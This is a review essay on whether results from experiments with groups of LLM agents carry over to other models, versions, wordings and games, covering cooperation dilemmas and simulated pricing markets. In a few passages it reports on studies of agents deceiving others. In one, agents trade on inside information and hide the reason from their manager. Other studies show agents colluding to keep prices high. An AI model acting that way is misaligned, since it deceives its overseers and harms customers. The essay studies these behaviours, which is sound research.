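# How far findings about groups of AI agents carry over to other models, versions and settings

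## What is claimed when a finding is said to hold for AI agents

Software agents built on large language models increasingly interact with one another when they set prices, divide up work and draw on shared resources. Researchers study these interactions by putting several agents into a simple game or a simulated workplace and recording what happens. Many then describe the result as something that "AI agents" do, though they tested one model or a handful. Results can depend heavily on the model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers competed in a simulated market. Sellers running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, while sellers running OpenAI's GPT-5 nano captured none of it. (The GPT-5 nano sellers' prices drifted so high that customers left, so this was not healthy competition either.) Whether a researcher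 reported that AI sellers collude would therefore have depended on which of the two models they tested.

The sentence "AI agents collude" leaves open which agents, in what circumstances and how reliably. Pinning those down takes some vocabulary.

### What goes into an experiment

An LLM agent is a large language model that has a role, a memory and a set of actions, and that acts repeatedly. The model itself only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies prompts, memory and tools and controls the order of turns. Lee's harness sent each seller a table of the last 20 rounds and the plan and lesson, each at most 40 words, that the seller had written the round before. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of deception in a multi-player game, the harness prompts every agent to write private thoughts that the other players never see. The same model might well behave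 differently in a different harness.

The system prompt is the standing instruction that the model receives before anything else. Lee's prompt told each agent that it was the pricing manager of a firm, that it should maximize profit over the long run, and that the game would last an unknown number of rounds. It did not mention coordination or reveal how demand responds to price. The scenario consists of the rules, payoffs and cover story. A run is one complete play of a scenario by one group of agents, which in Lee's market meant 200 rounds. Lee counts each run, not each round, as an observation because the rounds within a run depend on one another.

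A model family consists of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini or Llama. A model version is one release within a family, and a snapshot is a version frozen at a date. For example, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620, where the last eight digits give the date. Many recent models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate text the model works through before it answers. Lee chose the lowest setting that each company offered, which was off for Claude and DeepSeek and "minimal" for Gemini and GPT. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high effort and reported the three separately. A paper that says only that it tested "GPT" therefore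 leaves out the version, the snapshot and any reasoning setting.

### Five games

Most of the experiments use a few games that economists and biologists devised long before language models existed.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, use the standard payoffs. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In any single round, defecting scores more whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). But over ten rounds, two players who always defect get 10 points each, while two who always cooperate get 30 each.

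The public goods game extends this conflict to a group. In the version that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use, seven agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. With endowment $e$, contribution $c_i$, multiplier $\alpha$ and group size $N$, agent $i$ earns

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}.$$

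When all seven agents share one pot, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes, so the selfish choice is to contribute nothing. But if everyone contributes everything, each agent earns 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also let agents choose in each round between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions get another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on rewards and fines. Each token spent gives another member a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. If members keep all of these extra tokens, each earns 52 when everyone contributes everything and 40 when no one contributes.

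In the shared fishery, agents take from a common stock rather than add to it. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, give five agents a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, learn what the others took, and talk. Then the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons each, but it can take only 30 tons from a lake of 60 without shrinking the stock. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. Agents who empty the lake in the first month get 20 tons each, compared with 120 tons each if they keep to the sustainable catch for twelve months.

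*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a donor game in which every agent starts with 10 units. In each round the harness pairs a donor with a recipient, and the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. If both have 10 units and the donor gives 4, the donor ends with 6 and the recipient with 18. The same two agents never meet again, so a recipient cannot return the favor. Giving can benefit a donor only through reputation, because later partners see how it treated others. After 12 rounds the richer half of the agents survives into a new generation, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

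The naming game has no such conflict of interest. Flint Ashery and colleagues draw random pairs from a population of 24 agents. Each agent picks a letter from a list of ten, and both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. An agent has a memory of its last five encounters but no information that it belongs to a population. A convention has formed when all the agents keep choosing the same letter. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that rewarding matches is already known to produce conventions, so the game cannot show where the norms of language models come from. That seems right, but the game is still useful for studying which letter wins, how fast, and how hard it is to dislodge.

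### Cooperation, collusion and deception as measurements

Vallinder and Hughes define cooperation as acting for mutual benefit despite a chance to gain at others' expense. Experimenters measure this in different ways. Ye and colleagues use the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count the tokens each agent contributes, and call an agent a free rider if it gives 5 or fewer of its 20. Piatti and colleagues report how many months the stock survives and how many harvests exceed the sustainable level. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which repeats the fishery experiment, also describes agents as cooperating when they keep harvesting over time without depleting the stock. These measures can give different results. Well-meaning agents that cannot work out the sustainable catch will destroy the fishery, and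 so count as failing to cooperate if the measure is the stock's survival.

Collusion among sellers is explicit when they communicate and agree to keep prices up. It is tacit when prices rise in the wording of a note to the OECD, "without rivals having agreed to tamper with prices". A summary by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, raises the concern that algorithms could replace explicit collusion with the tacit kind, because they remove the need to communicate. Lee's sellers had no channel to talk through, so any collusion among them was tacit. The usual measure is the collusion index,

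$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi^M$ the profit if all sellers acted as one monopolist. In Lee's market those benchmarks are about 0.08 and 0.20, so an average profit of 0.14 gives an index of roughly one half. The index measures an outcome. It does not reveal whether the sellers understood what they were doing, and a low value can mean either fierce competition or absurdly high prices.

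Safety researchers also use "collusion" in another sense. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cases where agents jointly do something improper and hide the reason from their overseers. A result about one kind of collusion is not evidence about the other.

Definitions of deception vary even more. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent writes a private plan, announces a move to the group, and then acts. An agent breaks its commitment if its action differs from its announcement. The break counts as premeditated if the private plan already differed from the announcement and the agent followed the plan. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also counts a lie when an agent's action differs from its public promise, but each of its scenarios contains only one language model, so it does not observe agents reacting to one another. *Four Bridges*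 counts an agent as deceptive, even if it says nothing false, when it neither shares private information that the others need nor uses it to help them. The definition in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses the hidden-role game *Among Us*, includes speaking in ways that invite a wrong belief.

Agents can break promises without hurting anyone. In one of Shi and colleagues' games, five diners each choose a cheap or expensive meal and split the bill. Agents running Llama 4 Maverick broke their word 98.4 percent of the time, mostly by saying they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

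A deception rate also depends on its denominator. Onyame and colleagues place agents in a simulated trading firm with inside information. They record whether the agents trade on it, whether they hide the reason in their report to the manager, and whether they keep hiding it when asked directly. If agents trade improperly in 10 runs out of 100 and lie about it in 9, the deception rate is 90 percent among improper trades and 9 percent among all runs.

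### Five ways to generalize

A finding about one group of agents can extend in at least five separate directions.

A finding about a group of AI agents can carry over to other model families, as when a result from GPT agents reappears with Claude and Qwen. It can also carry over to later versions of the same family. This matters because companies replace their models often, so a published result may describe a model that is no longer in use.

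A finding can also hold when the wording changes. Ye and colleagues use the term "representation change" for cases where the same information is given to the agent in a different form, such as a table instead of a sentence. A design change alters what the agents know or how the scenario works. The distinction is not always clear. For example, Ye and colleagues count replacing "defect" with "exploit" as a representation change, although "exploit" implies a stronger moral judgement.

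The claim can be that a finding holds in other scenarios. Piatti and colleagues created shared-pasture and river-pollution scenarios with the same arithmetic as their fishery, but their agents still did better in the fishery. Results can also differ greatly between games with different payoffs. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game and broke it 61.9 percent of the time in another. Scenarios can also differ in group size. *In Search of Machine Normativity* discusses simulations of the naming game, based on choice probabilities taken from real models, in which small populations settle on different words from run to run while sufficiently large ones always settle on the same word.

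Finally, a finding can hold for other mixes of agents. A group is homogeneous if all its agents run the same model, and mixed otherwise. Shi and colleagues found that some models treat announcements as commitments and others treat them as empty talk. Neither habit necessarily causes trouble among copies of one model, but in mixed groups the mismatch left some agents consistently poorer than others.

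### Four strengths of claim

For each of these directions a researcher can claim more or less.

The weakest claim is that something can happen. A well-documented set of runs establishes it, and failure to reproduce the result in other models or settings does not refute it. This is often enough for safety purposes, because if a widely used model conceals insider trading, its users have a problem regardless of what other models do.

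A stronger claim is that an effect has the same direction everywhere, for instance that communication raises cooperation in every model tested. This requires comparison with a baseline, because a level such as "agents cooperate in 80 percent of rounds" has no direction on its own.

An even stronger claim is that the effect has the same magnitude. A follow-up paper, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), separates the signed effect of a change (the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it) from its absolute size. Both are worth reporting. A rise of ten points in one model and a fall of ten points in another are the same size but support opposite conclusions.

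The naming game shows that a finding can hold across models in direction but not in magnitude. In all four models that Flint Ashery and colleagues tested, populations settled on a convention. The researchers then added agents that always used a rival letter and measured how many it took to overturn the convention. The share needed ranged from 2 percent of the population with Llama 3 to 67 percent with Llama 2, and in Llama 3.1 populations the weaker convention gave way without any such agents. The Llama 3 populations were also larger and had shorter memories, so the model was not the only thing that differed.

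The strongest claim is that a finding holds for nearly all models, including untested ones. Ye and colleagues argue that statements about "LLM agents" in general need evidence from several leading models. That is a minimum, since a few models can show the same result by chance.

Suppose a team reports that letting agents talk before each round of the public goods game raises contributions. The team ran the game with Model A forty times with talk and forty times without, and the average contribution was 14 tokens with talk and 8 without. This is good evidence that talk can raise contributions and that it does so for Model A in this set-up. Another thousand runs with Model A would give a more precise estimate of the 6-token difference but no evidence about Model B.

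A second team repeats the experiment with models from three other companies and finds rises of 5, 1 and 1 tokens. All four model families now show a rise, which gives the claim about direction some support. The claim about magnitude has failed, because the average rise of 3.25 tokens is not close to the result for any of the four. Four families are also too few to establish that the rise occurs in "nearly all models". If a fifth of all models went the other way, four models drawn at random would still all show a rise about 41 percent of the time.

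Both teams called the other players "teammates". When a third team writes "other players" instead, talk no longer raises Model A's contributions. The agreement among four companies' models could not have revealed this effect of wording, because every model had read the same word. Similarly, trying fifty wordings on Model A would leave Model B untested. Another test mixes Model A with Model C, whose contributions rose by 1 token with talk when it was tested separately. The C agents promise generously and contribute nothing, the A agents stop contributing in response, and the average contribution is lower with talk than without it. The original claim that talk can raise contributions is still true, but talk lowered them in a mix of two models although it raised them in each model separately.

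### Stand-ins for people and agents as such

Some researchers use LLM agents as cheap substitutes for human subjects, to study how opinions spread or how a policy might work. Others want to know what AI agents will do once companies deploy them. Vallinder and Hughes place their donor game in the second group, and Flint Ashery and colleagues state that they do not treat language models as proxies for people. The games and software often look identical, but the two kinds of study need different tests.

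AI agents used as stand-ins for people have to match people. Li and Tao (2026) argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that an agent can produce a convincing transcript in character but reach its decisions in a way no human would. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that matching the human average is not enough either. They point out that language models tend to act like one "average persona", with too little variation between individuals. In a number-choosing game, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but picked the less popular ones much more rarely than people did. Fewer than half of the 21 simulation studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed explicitly checked the spread of behaviour.

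For a study of AI agents as such, human data are only an interesting comparison. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of 20 tokens on average, and people in the human experiment on which the game was modelled contributed 18.3. But the ratio of punishments to rewards was 1.66 among the people and 0.06 among the Llama agents. The result fails as a simulation of people, because the agents reached a similar level of contribution by other means. It can still be a sound observation about Llama agents without matching human behaviour, but it has to be tested with other model families, versions, wordings, scenarios and mixes of agents.

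Ye and colleagues address their warnings to researchers who simulate people, but their measurements also matter to companies that deploy agents. In their follow-up paper, rewriting the same persona in another format changed the rate of cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents by 75.2 percentage points, and between DeepSeek V3.2 agents by at most 7.7. Researchers using GPT-5.2 to stand in for human players should treat that change as measurement error, while for a company about to deploy GPT-5.2 agents, it is part of how the product behaves.

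## Cooperation games played by models from different companies

In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes kept a game and its prompts fixed and swapped the model to test whether the choice of model changes how agents cooperate. They compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. All three models are now old, but some of the experiment's problems recur in later work.

### The donor game

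Vallinder and Hughes ran each population of twelve agents, all using the same model, for ten generations. The richer half survived each generation and passed on its strategies. A donor could see what share of its holdings the recipient had last given away, what that recipient's partner had given the round before, and so on for up to three steps. They did five runs for each model.

On average, Claude populations grew richer over the generations. GPT-4o populations grew poorer in all five runs, and Gemini populations showed no clear trend. The final scores differ so much that the published charts use separate scales, which go up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. The theoretical maximum score is 30,720 units.

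These gaps exaggerate the differences in behaviour because every gift doubles in value and the gains compound. If all agents always gave away 20 percent of their holdings, the average score after 12 rounds would be about 37 units. At 50 percent it would be about 390, and at 80 percent about 5,400, so giving away four times as large a share produces a score about 145 times as high.

Runs of the same model also differed widely. Cooperation developed in three of the five Claude runs and failed in the other two, so a study with only one Claude run could have reported the opposite result. The first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 percent in the successful runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs some minimum of initial generosity for cooperation to develop. That may be right, but even if initial donations had no effect,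 the three successful runs would have the three highest initial donations by chance one time in ten.

In a second version, donors could also punish a recipient by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Average scores rose for Claude, fell sharply for Gemini and barely moved for GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 percent of encounters, which left everyone with fewer units. Claude agents punished in only 0.06 percent, or roughly four of the 7,200 encounters in five runs, so the punishments themselves cannot explain much of Claude's gain. The threat of punishment may have raised scores, since the prompt warned donors that others might punish them too, or the difference between the two sets of five runs may be due to chance.

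The ranking held under some changes to the game. Claude populations still improved and GPT-4o populations still declined when gifts grew by a factor of 1.5 or 3 instead of 2. But when donors saw only one step of history, Claude's improvement shrank and Gemini's occasional gains disappeared. Vallinder and Hughes did not test a wide range of prompts, and they conclude only that language models do not universally evolve cooperation, which one consistently failing model is enough to show.

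### Free riding by reasoning models

In early 2025 Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used their public goods game to compare conventional models with reasoning models, which companies train to reason at length before answering. All the agents in a game ran the same model, and each game lasted 15 rounds. The team ran the game five times with most models, but only once each with o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort because of their cost.

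| Model | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Choices of the sanctions group | Free riding (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
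| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

Every conventional model contributed more than every reasoning model, but all the reasoning models came from OpenAI. The company alone cannot explain the result, because OpenAI's two conventional models did not free-ride. However, o1-mini and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides reasoning, so reasoning may not be the cause.

The three rows for o3-mini give a cleaner comparison, because only the effort setting changes. Contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as effort increased, whereas they should have fallen if reasoning made agents selfish. Free riding was highest at high effort, but that figure comes from a single run in which agents swung between cooperation and defection. At low and medium effort, o3-mini agents mostly kept to about ten tokens whatever happened. "Free rider" describes the two o1 models much better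 than it describes reasoning models in general.

### Reasoning, model generation or the game

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. The models played four social dilemmas once each: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other. The researchers repeated every combination of models three times.

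All the recent models almost always defected, including Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off and Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode about 80 percent of the time. Comparing Gemini with and without reasoning is the most informative test of whether reasoning affects cooperation, because the researchers told Gemini without reasoning to answer directly but asked Qwen to think step by step.

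Switching reasoning on or off within one model also made little difference to cooperation in a much larger study. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 percent of rounds without reasoning and 26.5 percent with it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was half a percentage point. Reasoning could still affect cooperation through training. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all their models on text that reasoning models wrote, in which case switching reasoning off would not remove what a model learned from that text.

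No general trend across model generations explains the difference either. GPT-4o was the only older model in *CoopEval* and the only model that cooperated, but in Affonso's data Google's newer models cooperated far more than its older ones.

The game and the instructions probably account for much of the difference in results. GPT-4o never free-rode in the first public goods experiment but usually did in the second, even though each token contributed returned 0.5 tokens to the giver in the second, compared with 0.23 in the first when all seven agents shared a pot. The first game lasted 15 rounds, offered rewards and fines, and gave the agents no explicit goal. The second lasted one round, and the prompt told each agent to maximize its own points. Contributing nothing is the correct answer under that instruction. A model that defects there may be following instructions well, so the result is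 weak evidence of what it would do without them.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested how an instruction to maximize points affects play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With neutral wording, all five models usually opened by cooperating. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defect almost constantly, while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept cooperating under some conditions.

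But a selfish goal does not always prevent cooperation. Agents in the donor game were also told to maximize their own holdings, and some Claude populations still cooperated. In *CoopEval*, the same agents with the same goal captured 59 percent of the possible gain from cooperation when they met the same partner repeatedly, and 7 percent in a single round. Repetition gives a selfish agent a reason to cooperate because its partner can retaliate later.

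### Evidence for company styles

Even if the game matters this much, models from different companies could still differ consistently within one kind of game. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) argue in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* that they do, and that each company's models have a persistent "strategic fingerprint".

One study ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Six began with two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten programmed strategies, including tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The agents all played one another in five phases, with successful types gaining copies from one phase to the next. Matches had a fixed probability of ending after each round, and the agents knew this probability. The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and kept only two programmed strategies.

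| Tournament (chance that a match ends after each round) | Google cooperation rate | OpenAI cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo (10%) | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| The same models (25%) | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini (10%) | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| The same models (25%) | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| The same models (75%) | 2.2% | 95.7% |
| The same models, with a random player added each phase (10%) | 84.4% | 87.3% |
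| The same models and Claude 3 Haiku (10%) | 92.5% | 95.7% |

OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in all seven tournaments. The difference was largest in the tournament where most matches ended after a single round. Gemini almost always defected in that tournament and finished with 16 of the 24 places, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out.

The fingerprints record how often an agent cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. In the seventh tournament, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 62.6 percent of the time after rounds in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, compared with 47.3 percent for GPT-4o mini and 9.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 3 Haiku's overall cooperation rate of 95.8 percent was almost the same as GPT-4o mini's.

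The agents made almost 32,000 decisions, but Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and decisions within a tournament depend on one another. Claude played in only one tournament. OpenAI's result in the shortest matches is based on 194 decisions.

In some conditions, a model's version mattered more than the company that made it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 22 points more than Gemini 1.5 Flash when matches had a 10 percent chance of ending, and 30 points more when the chance was 25 percent. The newer Google and OpenAI models differed by only 2 and 10 points in those conditions.

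A single model's fingerprint also varied between tournaments. After an opponent exploited it, GPT-4o mini cooperated again 15.5 percent of the time in the ordinary tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending, and 47.3 percent of the time in the seventh tournament, which had the same chance of ending. The two tournaments differed mainly in their mix of opponents.

### Do the styles last?

If a company's models share a style of play, that style should persist in its new releases. *CoopEval* covers too few versions to test this. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tests newer models in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma. Affonso makes the broadest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public goods game.

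The results reverse the styles that Payne and Alloui-Cros described for Google and OpenAI. Among OpenAI's "mini" models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o mini to 38.5 percent with GPT-4.1 mini and 6.3 percent with GPT-5 mini. Among Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8.3 percent with Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 percent with Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 percent with Gemini 3. The comparisons within each series are reasonably clean because the models belong to the same product tier and faced the same opponents.

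*Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that two earlier Meta models behaved differently in the prisoner's dilemma. Llama 2 was more cooperative than people, while Llama 3 was consistently uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated.

Anthropic's models look steadier, with the four larger ones, Claude Sonnet and Opus in versions 4.5 and 4.6, all cooperating between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time. Affonso concludes that the company predicts cooperation better than model size, reasoning ability or generation does. But OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 percent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8 percent, so knowing that a model comes from either company is little help in predicting how it will play. The study also tested Claude's steadiness over a much shorter span of releases, since all its Claude models come from versions 4.5 and 4.6, while its OpenAI models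 run from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4.

The opponents also differed. Affonso had 16 mostly smaller models play one another and a set of programmed strategies, with five trials of each pairing. The nine larger models played only programmed strategies, with one trial each. This difference could produce the entire gap in cooperation between Claude's larger models, at about 70 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at about 39 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent after its opponent defected. An agent that responded this way would cooperate in about 71 percent of rounds against opponents that cooperate 75 percent of the time, and in about 40 percent against opponents that cooperate 40 percent of the time.

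Affonso also compared the vocabulary of the models' written reasoning, using a score from −1 to 1 that is positive when a model's text is more like that of its company's other models than that of competitors' models. Anthropic's models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI's −0.60, and the average across all companies was close to zero. Claude models seem to share a way of writing, with frequent references to fairness. But Haiku also writes this way and cooperates much less than the other Claude models, so models with similar vocabulary don't necessarily behave alike.

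Claude's reputation for forgiveness does not hold for every version either. Claude 3 Haiku usually cooperated after an opponent exploited it, but Claude Sonnet 4 did so in none of 50 trials by Pal and colleagues. Google's models look more consistent on this measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro also never cooperated after exploitation, and in Affonso's games Gemini 3 Flash cooperated only 0.3 percent of the time after any defection by its opponent. But GPT-4o never cooperated after exploitation in the same 50-trial test, so refusing to forgive does little to distinguish Google's models from those of other companies.

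### Where the rankings disagree

Each study gives a different order of companies.

| Study | Measure | Models, most cooperative first |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Final wealth in the donor game | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Gemini 1.5 Flash; GPT-4o |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Cooperation rate in the seventh tournament | Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini (practically tied); Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Pal and colleagues | Opening move under neutral wording | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B (tied); Gemini 2.5 Pro |
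| Tewolde and colleagues | Choices in one-shot dilemmas | GPT-4o; all others close to zero |
| Affonso, selected smaller models | Cooperation rate in repeated games | Gemini 3 Flash; GPT-4o mini; Claude Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 mini |
| Affonso, selected larger models | Cooperation rate in repeated games | Claude Opus 4.6; Gemini 3 Pro; GPT-5.4 |

Claude models come first or tie for first in most of the repeated games, though not among the smaller models. This is the best evidence that models from the same company share a style of play. Neither Google's nor OpenAI's models consistently rank above the other's. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o in the donor game but cooperated less than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in the prisoner's dilemma.

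Differences in tier make these rankings hard to interpret. One run of the donor game cost $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $6.90 with GPT-4o and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the comparison between Anthropic and Google also compared an expensive model with a very cheap one. Tier can greatly change how a model plays. When Pal and colleagues announced that a match would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated until the last round and then defected. In Affonso's ten-round games, the much smaller GPT-5 nano cooperated less than 2.7 percent of the time in every round.

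Another obstacle is that the donor game populations consisted of copies of one model, while the tournaments and *CoopEval* mixed models. Agents may treat copies of themselves differently from other agents, though perhaps not because they recognise them. Za, Panos and Čuhel found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperated just as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other player's choices were correlated with their own.

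Games that rely on the same mechanism can give opposite results. In the donor game, information about earlier partners helped Claude populations cooperate. When Tewolde and colleagues gave agents this additional history, the agents' share of the possible gain fell from 32 to 23 percent.

Results disagree even when studies test the same model version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in *CoopEval* but cooperated about 70 percent of the time in Affonso's repeated games. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous contributor in the public goods experiment. Its behavior differed even between two versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the tests by Pal and colleagues, it always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation. In Affonso's data, it cooperated only 14.3 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22.2 percent of the time after its opponent defected.

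The letters used to label the choices may explain the difference. Pal and colleagues always used the letter L for cooperation, so a preference for that letter would look like a preference for cooperating. Affonso varied the letters and says the one standing for cooperation could change between rounds, which might lead a weaker model to misread the history. Running Llama with both labelling schemes in the same game would show how much of the difference comes from the letters.

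## Pricing and auction experiments with one model and with several

The cooperation games are hard to compare because almost every team designed its own. Pricing experiments are easier to compare, because several teams put language models into the same simulated market, which economists had already used to study simpler pricing algorithms. Each seller offers one product that costs 1 to make. Customers choose one of the products or buy nothing, and the share of them who buy from seller $i$ is

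$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+\sum_{j} e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}},$$

where $p_i$ is the seller's price. Its profit for the round is $(p_i-1)q_i$. A seller that cuts its price draws customers away from its rivals, but if all sellers raise their prices together, some customers buy nothing. With two sellers, ordinary competition leads to a price of 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The agents never see the formula and have to learn from past prices and sales.

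### GPT-4 under two sets of instructions

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 sellers in this market for 300 rounds. They chose GPT-4 after testing five models on the easier task of pricing as the only seller. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1, Claude Instant, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 never did, and two of the three Claude 2.1 runs ended early because the model refused to set a price. Choosing a competent model was reasonable, but the main finding therefore comes from the only one of the five that priced well.

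The team wrote two versions of the instructions, both making long-run profit the top priority. The "profit" wording repeated that aim and warned against actions that would undermine it. The "undercutting" wording encouraged riskier experiments and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. The team ran each version 21 times, giving both sellers the same text.

Prices ended above the competitive level under both wordings, but the profit wording led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. Under the undercutting wording, the average price was 1.69 and sellers earned 28.6 per round, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly. Their collusion index, the share of that gap they captured, was about 0.55. When the team asked new agents whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, they answered yes 20 times out of 20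 under either wording, so the extra sentence seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to rather than what they knew about demand.

The team also added to the undercutting wording that profit received sooner is better than profit received later. In economic theory, this preference makes collusion harder to sustain, but the average price was again 1.69.

The agents' written plans give some idea of why prices stayed high. Fish and colleagues rewound their recorded games, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence, and let the agent set its next price again. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised prices by an average of 0.039, and one about undercutting the competitor lowered them by 0.038. Both tests also erased the agent's other notes, but that cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The effects are small compared with the 0.22 by which prices exceeded the competitive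 level even under the undercutting wording.

The August 2026 version of the paper adds a repeat with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, which the team ran 21 times in February 2026 using the profit wording. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19, which gives an index of

$$\Delta = \frac{27.19-22.29}{33.75-22.29} \approx 0.43.$$

Prices above the competitive level reappeared two years later in a much more capable model, GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 sellers captured less than half of the available gain, while GPT-4 sellers with the same wording captured nearly all of it. The instructions also moved from the user's message to the system prompt, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. The team did not try the undercutting wording on GPT-5.2, so this experiment can't show whether the newer model is as sensitive to wording. In a separate follow-up, the team also found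 above-competitive pricing, to varying degrees, among Claude and Gemini models.

### Four companies' models in one market

Lee kept the demand formula but used four sellers instead of two. The sellers ran on the cheapest current model from each of four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. In four setups all the sellers used the same model, in six two sellers used one model and two used another, and in one each seller used a different model. Lee ran each of the eleven setups 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

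With four sellers, the competitive price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05. Sellers gain more from colluding but also have more reason to undercut each other. If three sellers charge the monopoly price and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth seller's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08.

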